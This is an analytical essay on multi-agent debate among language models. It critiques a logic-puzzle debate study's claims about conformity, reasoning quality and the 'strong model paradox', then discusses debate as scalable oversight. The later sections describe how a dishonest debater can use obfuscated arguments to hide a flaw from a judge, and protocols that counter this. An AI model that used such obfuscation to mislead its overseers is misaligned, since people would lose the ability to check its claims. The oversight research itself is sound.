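At every size, the group's final score is lower than the share of puzzles that at least one agent had solved at the start. The whole improvement in the vote could therefore have come from correct answers spreading between agents. This isn't proof, because the groups may also have solved puzzles that no agent had solved at the start.

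The last column allows for more new solutions. If the share of four-player puzzles that at least one agent solved at the start was close to the minimum of 71%, agents later solved at least 32 puzzles that none of them had solved before. The spread of correct answers between agents can't explain that, though extra attempts could. But the starting share may have been much higher, since 159 correct solutions are enough to cover all 150 puzzles.

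The groups also often ended with a wrong answer when one member had started with the right one. At least one agent began with the correct solution on at least 92 of the eight-player puzzles, but the groups got only 54 right, so this happened on at least 38 puzzles. A perfect judge choosing among the three agents' first solutions would have scored higher than the debate at every puzzle size.

Simply counting answers does not fit the results well either. The group vote was correct on 26 four-player puzzles at first and 104 at the end, so on at least 78 of the puzzles the groups eventually solved, no more than one agent had started with the full solution. A lone agent seems unlikely to prevail if the others only count answers. However, its partners may have already been right about most of the players, in which case it had to persuade them about only one or two roles.

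### Answering again without the others

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that the puzzle experiment lacks. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: without seeing the others' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

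| Condition | Average agent, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Answering again alone | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Seeing the others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

The average agent scored nine points higher after seeing the other agents' answers and reasoning than it did at first. It also gained more than five of those points when it answered again alone. Seeing the others' answers added a little over two points, and seeing their reasoning added another 1.4. The group's vote was no more accurate after the full exchange than after each agent answered again alone, because the exchange corrected 107 of the group's answers but made another 107 wrong. It also used 57% more text.

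Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent finished with the right answer 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. But these agents were copies of one model choosing from a list after a single exchange. A strong agent with a step-by-step deduction might do better against two weak ones.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines when an agent decides on its answer. The experimenters made each agent answer immediately after reading a peer's message, before it could write any reasoning. Among the cases where the agent went on to change its answer, the immediate answer already showed the change 65% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 22% when the agent reconsidered alone. Two other models showed a difference in the same direction. These early changes could be copying, but the agent had read the whole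 message and may have taken in any argument it contained. The result counts against the idea that agents usually find their mistakes while writing their reply.

Agents do not adopt everything they read. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, models debated political and social questions and ended with their initial choice in more than 90% of comparisons. These questions have no single right answer, so peers may have had no mistakes to point out.

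### What the puzzle experiment leaves open

Wu and colleagues tested each model alone on 100 six-player puzzles to sort the models into strong, medium and weak. They conclude that the strongest agent sets a limit on what its group can do, but their comparison of accuracy before and after debate omits that agent's own score, which could have been higher than the group's. For example, if one agent had given 60 of the 102 correct first solutions to the eight-player puzzles, it would have scored 40% alone, compared with the group's 36% after debate.

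They also had no control group that made the same number of attempts without reading one another's messages. On four-player puzzles, a fair test would let each agent write its ten responses alone, or take a vote among 30 independent solutions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, one extra attempt was enough to match the vote after a full exchange, so nine extra attempts could have a considerable effect.

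The supervisor, GPT-5, can also affect the vote. In a team of three, it decides a player's role when all three agents choose differently. Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They describe GPT-5 as breaking ties over a player, but its instructions ask for a solution to the whole puzzle, so one tie may have been enough for it to replace the group's entire answer. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 broke ties in the vote before debate. If it did so only afterwards, some of the improvement in the vote comes from GPT-5's decisions. The supervisor plays no part in the average agent's improvement.

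Wu and colleagues hold that the debate itself produced the gains. Their best evidence is that agents sometimes abandoned a wrong majority answer, which a vote on the first answers would have kept. These reversals were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a correct final answer. However, an agent could have followed a good argument, deferred to a stronger teammate, or solved the puzzle on a later attempt. The most informative cases would be puzzles that all three agents got wrong at first. If groups solved more of these than the same agents did by answering again alone, the difference could not come from spreading a correct first answer.

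## Three standards for good debate and how they were measured

Because a rise in accuracy can have several explanations, Wu and colleagues also looked at what happened during the debates. They proposed three standards, or desiderata, for a good debate about a problem with a checkable answer, and for each they named signs an experimenter could look for.

| Standard | What it asks of a debate | Observable signs |
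|---|---|---|
| Inclusive deliberation | Participants consider and respond to one another's arguments, and the majority does not silence the minority | Agents revise their positions after valid counterarguments, and groups adopt correct answers that only a minority held |
| Rationale over assertion | Participants support their positions with checkable evidence and consistent logic | Changes of position go with the validity of the arguments, and not with how confident a speaker sounds or how many agents agree |
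| Advancement of understanding | Participants and observers come away with a clearer grasp of the problem | Agents correct their early mistakes by exchanging reasons, and do more than add up independent guesses |

These signs overlap. An agent that gives up a wrong answer because of a valid objection would meet all three standards, though an experimenter can't tell from the change of answer alone whether the objection caused it.

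Wu and colleagues measured advancement of understanding least directly. Their evidence is the rise in accuracy, which could also come from pooling, and they did not test whether an observer would learn anything by reading a debate. One could test for understanding by giving agents a new puzzle after each debate that requires the same deduction. An agent that had only picked up an answer would do no better on the new puzzle than it would have before the debate.

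### The duty to defend a claim

The standard of rationale over assertion has a predecessor in argumentation theory. From the 1970s, the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, an approach that sets rules for resolving disagreements by argument. One rule is that anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked. Oregon State University's *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments* presents this to students as the burden-of-proof rule.

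van Eemeren (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, gives the example of a Mr. Geertsma, whom a newspaper quoted in 1981. He alleged that something must have cost a fortune and that the money had to come from somewhere, admitted that he couldn't prove it, and said that finding out was not his responsibility. Under the rule it was, because he had made the allegation. In the same way, an agent that calls Peter the spy can't answer a challenge by telling the others to prove that he isn't.

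Under the duty to defend, a speaker has to defend a claim only after it is challenged. Under rationale over assertion, speakers should give reasons from the start, and the observable sign is that listeners change their positions when an argument is valid. A debate would therefore fail this second standard if an agent gave excellent reasons but its teammates ignored them.

The puzzle procedure requires agents to give reasons but not to defend them. After reading an objection, an agent writes a new solution and explanation but may leave the objection unanswered. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, consider this a general weakness of debates where agents only see one another's answers. They added a step in which one agent responds directly to another's reasoning before the other revises. The responding agent can support, rebut or refine the reasoning, or ask a question.

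With a Qwen model on three tests, this step raised the average agent's accuracy by 3.6 points over ordinary debate, and the accuracy of the majority vote by 3.5 points. The agents in the puzzle experiment already did part of this, since they had to say whom they disagreed with and why. The step also gives agents more text to work from, so the gain may not come entirely from engaging with one another.

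### What agents did from each starting position

To test for inclusive deliberation, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent was right about a player's role before the group debated that player, and whether the agent was in the majority, in the minority, or in a group with no majority. For each starting position, they calculated a correction rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent was right about that player after the round. The name is a little misleading for agents that started out right, because they only had to keep their answer.

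| Starting position | Agent | Right after the round |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct majority | All models | Over 97% |
| In a wrong majority | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4% |
| In a wrong majority | GPT-5 mini | 30.0% |
| In a wrong majority | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the default team | 3.6% |

According to the caption of Wu and colleagues' chart, the figures for wrong majorities cover agents that start in the majority and so already have the wrong answer. The paper's text describes agents "facing" an incorrect majority and weak ones being swayed by the group, which wrongly suggests a lone agent giving in to the others. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a later paper on when to overrule a majority vote, cites the 3.6% figure as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments to conform, but the figure describes agents that started out wrong and almost always stayed wrong.

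An agent can abandon a correct judgment under majority pressure only if it starts in a correct minority. Wu and colleagues found that agents kept a correct minority position more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which they interpret as a bias towards the agent's first answer. However, unbiased agents could show the same pattern, because an agent that solved the puzzle properly has good grounds to keep its answer, while one that made a mistake has to find it first. A better test of stubbornness would be whether wrong agents keep their answers after reading a sound objection.

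The low correction rates in wrong majorities may also reflect a shortage of good arguments. In a team of three, an agent in a wrong majority has at most one teammate with the right answer. If all three agents agree on the wrong role, no agent argues for the right one. The starting positions do not distinguish between these cases.

In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 14% accuracy when it had one correct peer and 5.6% when it had none. They also found that, among agents that were wrong and kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct peer. A rate of 3.6% is therefore not good evidence that an agent ignores correct arguments, since it may have seen very few.

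Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini may have higher rates because they are better at recognising a good objection, or simply because they are more likely to solve the puzzle on another attempt. Wu and colleagues also report that Flash-Lite's correction rates differed significantly from one team to another, so teammates matter too.

### Conformity in other experiments

Testing whether a majority drives agents away from right answers requires agents that start out right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports such an experiment with 23 models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct answers, and four unanimous wrong peers reversed 22.8%. On the two other tests, one wrong peer reversed 36.5% and 42.5%.

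When one peer gave the correct answer and the rest were wrong, the MMLU figure fell from 22.8% to 15.3%. The paper attributes this improvement to what the dissenter said, though a dissenter might help simply by breaking the group's unanimity, as in Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s. The result is some evidence for the idea behind inclusive deliberation, that a minority can help a group when others consider what it says.

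Following the majority can sometimes improve an agent's answer, however. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates cases in which the majority's answer is better than the agent's own from cases in which it is worse. In groups of language models, a single switch to a better or worse answer could decide whether the group gained or lost from working together.

Hao and colleagues found a similar mix. In 960 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without supporting reasons. The switch corrected a mistake in 349 cases, introduced one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. The researchers also discouraged agents from conforming when they expected them to do so, without using any information about which agents were right. This reduced both good and bad changes and had no detectable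 effect on accuracy. Making agents more independent is not enough to meet the standard, because a group also needs its members to adopt a peer's answer when it is right.

### Reversing a wrong majority

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each type of transition contributed to the final smooth accuracy on a puzzle. There are 12 transitions, because each of the six starting positions can lead to a right or wrong outcome. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the estimated weights from becoming too large when the predictors overlap.

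Most agents that started right stayed right. Agents relatively rarely left a wrong majority and ended up right, but this transition had the largest positive weight, which rose sharply as the puzzles got bigger. Moving from a correct majority to a wrong answer had an increasingly negative weight. Wu and colleagues take these results to show that success depends on overturning a wrong consensus.

Some of this association is expected from arithmetic alone, because each reversal is a case in which an agent ended up right about a player. When a team is split two to one and the dissenter is right, the team's vote becomes correct if one agent in the majority switches sides.

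The arithmetic doesn't obviously explain why the weight rises with puzzle size, though. One role is a quarter of the score on a four-player puzzle but only an eighth on an eight-player puzzle, so correcting it should directly help less. Perhaps an agent that corrects one role in a large puzzle then works out several others that depended on it. But the same pattern would appear if an agent solved the whole puzzle on a later attempt, correcting several roles at once without learning anything from its teammates.

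### Scoring the reasons

To assess rationale over assertion, Wu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the reasons that agents gave for agreeing or disagreeing with one another. The grader scored them from 1 to 4:

| Score | Reasons for disagreeing | Reasons for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "chaos" | Incoherent, such as disagreeing with an agent that chose the same role without a sound argument | Incoherent, such as agreeing with an agent that chose a different role without a sound argument |
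| 2, "dangerous" | Only notes that the roles differ, or attacks correct reasoning | Only notes that the roles match |
| 3, "promising" | Points out a real error but explains it wrongly or incompletely | Recognises an error or limitation but gives too little support or still makes a wrong decision |
| 4, "solid" | Points out a real error and explains it soundly | Recognises an error or limitation, argues soundly and behaves correctly |

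Suppose an agent calls Peter a knight in the four-player puzzle and a teammate disagrees. The teammate earns a 2 if it only says that it chose spy instead. It could earn a 4 by arguing that if Peter were a knight, there would be either no knaves or two, so both of his claims would be true, and his statement that exactly one of them is true would be false. It should earn a 3 if it argues that Peter can't be a knight because his statement is false. The conclusion is right, but the statement is in fact true.

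The agreement scale has no clear score for an agent that checks a teammate's correct proof, finds no errors, and explains why each step holds. This is more than noting that the roles match, but the descriptions of scores 3 and 4 both involve recognising an error or limitation.

Wu and colleagues applied the scale to two mixed teams on six-player and eight-player puzzles and counted scores of 3 and 4 as high quality. They called an agent rational if it followed a highly rated opinion, whether its own or a teammate's. Rational agents were right after the round more than 90% of the time. Irrational agents were right less than 55% of the time, apparently except for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues conclude that being receptive to valid counterarguments is critical for correcting errors.

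### The "strong model paradox"

Wu and colleagues also looked at how an agent's high-quality opinions affected its teammates. On eight-player puzzles, teammates were right 80% of the time when GPT-5 mini, a strong model, gave highly rated reasons, but 93% of the time when GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, gave them. The researchers call this a strong model paradox and suggest that weaker teammates can't tell how good an opinion is.

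But the two models had different teammates:

| Model giving the reasons | Its teammates | Teammates right after the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (strong) | Qwen-Flash (medium) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (weak) | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (weak) | Qwen-Flash (medium) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (strong) | 93% |

Because each team has one strong, one medium and one weak agent, the strong agent's teammates are always weaker than the weak agent's teammates. So the weak agent's teammates would probably be right more often even if nobody gave any reasons. (Wu and colleagues label GPT-5 mini's setting differently in the results and in the list of teams, but only one of the two graded teams includes the model.)

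A made-up example shows how easily this could produce the result. Suppose Qwen-Flash is right 90% of the time in both teams, Flash-Lite 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%. With equal numbers of cases, GPT-5 mini's teammates (Qwen-Flash and Flash-Lite) would average 80% and GPT-4.1 mini's (Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) would average 93%, regardless of what anyone said to them.

The difficulty of the puzzles may add to the effect. A weak model probably gives good reasons mostly when the deduction is easy, and its teammates are then likely to be right too. A strong model can also give good reasons about difficult roles that its teammates get wrong. A fair comparison would show the same listeners reasons from both models about the same players. Without that comparison, we need not assume that a strong model's good reasons are less helpful.

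### How the solution affects the scores

Wu and colleagues included the puzzle's solution in the grader's instructions. This is understandable, because a model that can't solve a puzzle may approve a fluent argument for the wrong role. But because the grader had the solution when it judged the arguments, the link between good reasons and right answers is hard to interpret.

Two bad arguments about Peter get different scores, though it would be hard to say that the higher-scoring one has better logic. One agent wrongly claims that Peter's statement is false and concludes that he can't be a knight. This argument gets a 3, which counts as high quality, because it opposes a wrong answer. Another agent correctly claims that the statement is true but overlooks that spies can tell the truth, and so concludes that Peter must be a knight and that the agent calling him a spy is wrong. This argument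 gets a 2, which doesn't count as high quality, because it attacks a correct answer.

The agreement score also depends partly on the outcome, because an agent has to behave correctly to earn a 4. Agents that follow their own highly rated opinions therefore tend to be right partly because being right helped them earn the rating. If a grader never read the arguments and gave high scores to every reason in favour of the right role, agents that followed highly rated opinions would be right every time, even if the reasons were nonsense.

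The grader's scores reflect something about the agents' arguments as well as their answers. An agent could choose the right role and still earn only a 2 for noting that a teammate had chosen it too, and it could earn a 3 for recognising a problem but then agreeing with another wrong answer. The results do not show how much the arguments and answers each contributed to the scores, and Wu and colleagues do not report checking the grades against a person's.

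Another problem is that the 90% figure includes agents that were right before the round. Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time however their reasons were rated, so a high rate among rational agents may mostly reflect their starting answers. A test of correction would take only the agents that began with a wrong answer and compare how often those that followed good reasons ended up right with how often the rest did.

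Even that comparison would leave other explanations open. Good reasons and right answers are both more likely when the deductions are easy or the model is capable. Nobody removed the reasons from any debate to see whether the agents would still correct their mistakes. The study therefore shows that good ratings and right answers went together, but not that the reasons caused the corrections.

### An experiment that could test the reasons

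A better experiment would stop a debate just before an agent responds, then run the next step several times with different messages from its teammates. The puzzle, the agent and its earlier answer would stay the same. The comparison could include these conditions:

| What the agent reads | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its teammates | How often it changes its answer just by trying again |
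| Its teammates' chosen roles | The effect of a bare assertion |
| The same roles, with an equally long explanation from another puzzle | The effect of extra text that looks like reasoning |
| The same roles, with a flawed explanation | The effect of relevant but bad reasons |
| The same roles, with a valid explanation | The effect of good reasons |

The most informative comparison is between a valid and a flawed explanation for the same correct role. (A wrong role can't have a valid explanation, because a valid argument from the puzzle's true facts can't reach a false conclusion.) If agents with a wrong answer correct themselves more often after the valid explanation, its validity made a difference. If they correct themselves equally often after both, they are responding to the answer or to the presence of an explanation.

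The experimenter would need to count agents that started with a wrong answer separately from those that started with a right one, to see whether good reasons correct mistakes and bad reasons introduce them. A program could check the explanations without being given the solution. It could go through all 81 assignments in a four-player puzzle and test whether each step follows from the statements, the hint and the earlier steps.

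This would be fairly easy to set up for the puzzles. The agents' instructions list each teammate's role and reasoning on separate lines, so the experimenter could delete or replace the reasoning and leave the role. The experimenter would also have to do this throughout the record of earlier rounds, which repeats the original explanations.

Hao and colleagues have already tested some of this experiment's conditions, though they did not control whether the peers' reasoning was valid. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer both alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer when it could also see the reasoning. The agent corrected a mistake in 146 of these cases, introduced one in 166, and was wrong both before and after in the other 175. This split may not be typical, because these agents had already resisted the answers without reasoning, but it shows that reasons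 can move an agent toward or away from the correct answer.

Their work also shows why experiments need irrelevant text as a control. In a separate test on questions chosen because agents seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer 64.8% of the time when a peer only said it was correct, and 78.2% of the time when the peer added general text that didn't help solve the question. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same text lowered the rate from 23.8% to 11.8%. Researchers who only compared answers with and without explanations could mistake such effects for the effect of reasons.

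In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) replaced the messages that models receive from their peers in a debate with explanations of unrelated problems. On 1,017 hard arithmetic problems, teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% after an ordinary debate, 63.2% with the unrelated explanations, and 61.0% when each copy revised its answer alone. Relevant messages gave these small models no benefit. But the unrelated explanations replaced the peers' answers as well as their reasons, so the harm may have come from the models copying each other's wrong answers.

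Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the full experiment in *When Debate Helps*. They took saved debates in which at least one first answer was right and at least one was wrong, and changed only what an agent read from its peers. In one comparison, they removed every stated answer from correct and wrong explanations and matched the two in length. They then measured the odds that the agent gave to the right answer.

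The odds were higher after the correct explanation for both models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on both sets of questions. On average, the log odds were higher by about 2 for OLMo, which makes the odds roughly seven times as high, and by about 5 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the content of a reason can affect a model even when nobody tells it the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also had the agents write new answers after reading three short messages that supported the right answer without explaining it. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%, but it was 31.5% when the messages no longer named the answer. Assertions without reasons can therefore also produce large corrections, at least when they are true. An experimenter who saw only the improved answers might attribute the improvement to good reasoning.

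## What a reason adds to an answer

On Smullyan's island, a knight can truthfully say "I am a knight," and a knave or a spy can say it falsely, so a visitor who hears it learns nothing about the speaker. Similarly, a judge who hears a debater say "my answer is correct" learns nothing about whether it is, if debaters with wrong answers say this as often as debaters with right ones.

### Likelihood ratios

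The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one possibility over another. For a message $m$ about an answer that is either right or wrong, it is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(m \mid \text{right})}{P(m \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The judge multiplies the odds that the answer is right by this ratio:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{LR} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose a judge thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. If every debater claims to be correct, that claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

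Now suppose the judge asks for reasons and, to use invented figures, finds the rationale convincing for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A convincing rationale has a ratio of 2 (80% divided by 40%), which raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to 67%. An unconvincing one has a ratio of 1/3 (20% divided by 60%), which lowers the probability to 25%. A judge who accepts answers with convincing rationales and rejects the rest will be correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

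The benefit comes from the gap between the two percentages. If a debater learns to write convincing rationales for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio of the two falls to about 1.06. The same judge now accepts nearly every answer and is correct about 53% of the time, even though the rationales are more convincing.

A bare assertion can also be strong evidence if the speaker has a known record. Suppose an agent identifies 90% of roles correctly and its mistakes are split equally between the two wrong roles. It will call Peter the spy 90% of the time when he is the spy and 5% of the time when he isn't, so the assertion is 18 times as likely if he is the spy. A judge who initially thought there was a one-in-three chance that Peter was the spy should raise that to 90%.

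But an agent's record is relevant only if the agent built it under the same conditions. If a coin toss decides which answer a debater must defend, even the best solver will assert the answer it is assigned, and the ratio is 1 again.

### Why a wrong answer should be harder to support

The argument for asking for reasons gives grounds to expect a gap between right and wrong answers. It has three premises:

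1. A rationale sets out the steps from the facts to the answer.
2. Checking a step takes less work than solving the puzzle.
3. A rationale for a wrong answer has a faulty step somewhere.

If all three hold, a judge who checks the steps can reject wrong answers without being able to solve the puzzle.

Rationales often skip steps. Wu and colleagues limited their agents' initial explanations to under 100 words, which is not much for a puzzle with nine players. A judge must then either fill in the gaps, which means doing part of the solving, or risk missing an error. A rationale doesn't have to describe how the model found its answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from.

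The work of checking also adds up. Each step may be easy to check, but a judge can't check a million of them.

The third premise holds for deduction, where valid steps from true facts can't lead to a false conclusion, but not for questions about evidence. A traveller can reason well from thirty years of weather records that a week in August will be dry, and it may still rain. Even in deduction, a faulty step doesn't prove the answer wrong. People sometimes reach right answers by bad arguments, so a judge who rejected every answer with a flawed rationale would reject some right ones.

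One false rationale for the four-player puzzle is "Olivia lies, so she is the spy and Peter is a knight." Olivia does lie, but that doesn't prove she is the spy, because knaves lie too. A judge who notices this knows that the rationale fails but doesn't yet know whether its conclusion is false.

The judge can check by testing the conclusion against Peter's statement. If Olivia is the spy and Peter is a knight, Rachel and Violet must be knights too. The number of knaves is then zero, which is even, and the number of liars is one, Olivia, which is odd. That makes both of Peter's claims true, but a knight could not have said that exactly one of them was true.

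The judge can do this with two counts and without knowing the real solution, but has to think to test Peter's statement, which the rationale never mentions.

### Showing that an answer fits, and that no other does

A judge can check whether a complete set of roles fits the puzzle by testing each statement and the hint. This takes five checks for the four-player puzzle and only ten for a nine-player puzzle.

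Showing that no other assignment fits can take much more work. With four players and exactly one spy, there are four choices for the spy and two possible roles for each of the other three players, which makes $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ assignments. With nine players and one spy, there are $9 \times 2^8 = 2{,}304$.

If the judge knows that the puzzle has only one solution, any assignment of roles that fits the clues must be that solution. The judge can therefore check a complete answer without an explanation, so a reason adds little. A reason adds more if the answer is only "Peter is the spy", because the other three players could then have any of eight combinations of roles. Stating those players' roles would be a good enough reason.

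If the judge doesn't know that there is only one solution, a good rationale can shorten the search. The worked solution of the four-player puzzle covered all 32 assignments in five cases, because showing that Olivia was lying ruled out many of them at once.

An opponent can also help by refuting a false claim that a solution is unique. It only has to produce one other assignment that fits, which the judge can check as easily as the original. If the opponent finds none, that is evidence of uniqueness, and its strength depends on the opponent's ability and motivation. If the opponent would find an existing rival nine times out of ten, its failure to produce one has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of uniqueness.

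### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues used a similar progression in 2018 to argue that debate could let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. They drew on complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, and exponential if, for example, the time or memory needed doubles with every extra player.

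Let $H$ be a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, and let $q$ be the question. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", and $\forall$ means "for every".

| What happens | Formula | In the puzzle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | $H(q)$ | Does this assignment fit? | P |
| A debater offers $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | Is there an assignment that fits? | NP |
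| An opponent replies with $y$ | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | Is there one that fits and has no rival? | $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$ |
| The debaters take many turns | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \ldots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | Not needed | PSPACE |

P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof was to find. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

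One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The total is too high, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Bob picks the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven divisions they are disagreeing about a single number. If Alice ends up defending 91 as a prime, the judge only needs to check that it is 7 times 13. For a range up to a billion, thirty divisions are enough.

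Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. They don't expect practical learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and their proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power in its theory of how little a judge needs to check. The theory predicts that the number of checks grows only logarithmically, much as doubling the range of numbers adds only one more division to the prime-counting debate. The paper lists whether debates between real language models scale this way as one of its open problems.

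### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know which half of Alice's answer is wrong. The main objection to relying on a debater's reasons is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong but have no feasible way to find the error.

A dishonest debater might argue that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes, because it has no factors below some number $X$ and none between $X$ and its square root. A standard test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. One of the debater's claims must then be false, since every number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. But an honest opponent has no known efficient way to always tell which one. If it did, it could keep narrowing the range until it found the factor, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers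 efficiently on an ordinary computer.

The opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same of a correct argument, so the judge is left with a bare assertion. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them will miss it 90% of the time. A correct argument is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to pass the check as the flawed one.

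*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in earlier experiments where people debated physics problems, and that they were hard to distinguish from honest ones. A judge who learned to be suspicious of the factoring argument might therefore still miss other obfuscated arguments.

The problem matters for arguments too long to check in full, which are also the ones where a judge most needs help. It doesn't affect the four-player puzzle, because a judge can check all five cases.

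Several theorists have proposed ways around it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge consults people a fixed number of times. For example, a person might read the same small number of sentences from a legal contract, however long the contract is. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the disadvantage is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge.

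Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the opponent, Bob, respond without having to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob could give each claim a probability of 50%. One of these is too high and the other too low, but Alice doesn't know which is which, so she can't reliably win.

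This method rejects some correct arguments. Bob can defeat a delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims, so an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. The precise condition has been difficult to state. Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper.

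*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this condition into a rule of the debate. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims to examine. In the paper's example, the judge will accept a claim if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers meet them, so at least one-sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. That is at least a quarter of the list, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one paper from it at random. With ten independent picks, his chance is about 94%.

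If Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

When subclaims need arguments of their own, Bob's chance of finding the error shrinks with each layer. With a 25% chance per layer, it is one in 64 after three layers. That is still far better than searching the almost one million items at the bottom of three layers in which each claim has 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box (something it can query but whose workings it can't use).

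These methods suit arguments from many pieces of evidence better than strict proofs. One false step is enough to undermine a proof's conclusion, so every proof is as sensitive as it could be. If one of a proof's 1,000 necessary steps is wrong, a randomly sampled step has a one in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one. The sensitivity rule would exclude the proof even if it were correct, so a debater would have to find a more robust way to support the same conclusion.

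*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent altogether and studies interactive proofs, in which a single prover has to convince the judge.

### How people respond to arguments about logic problems

A rationale also helps only if the judge can tell good steps from bad ones. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this on short logic problems. In the best-known problem, the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

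In *Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), students discussed this task in small groups, and 70% to 80% of them solved it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that only 10% to 20% of people solve it alone.

This improvement might have come from a confident member imposing an answer rather than from the arguments. Trouche and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted the right answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong one.

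Trouche and colleagues gave people printed arguments to remove the influence of confidence. They asked 42 students three trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though many people say 10. After answering each question, the student read an earlier participant's argument. The arguments for right and wrong answers were similar in length.

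| Student's first answer | Argument | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | For the right answer | 18 of 40 |
| Right | For the wrong answer | 0 of 35 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't directly give a likelihood ratio for an undecided judge. The students who rejected the wrong arguments had already solved the problem, so they may have relied more on their own solution than on any flaw in the argument.

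A later experiment deals with this difficulty. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined. Fifty people who gave that wrong answer read an argument for each side, and 21 (42%) switched to the right answer.

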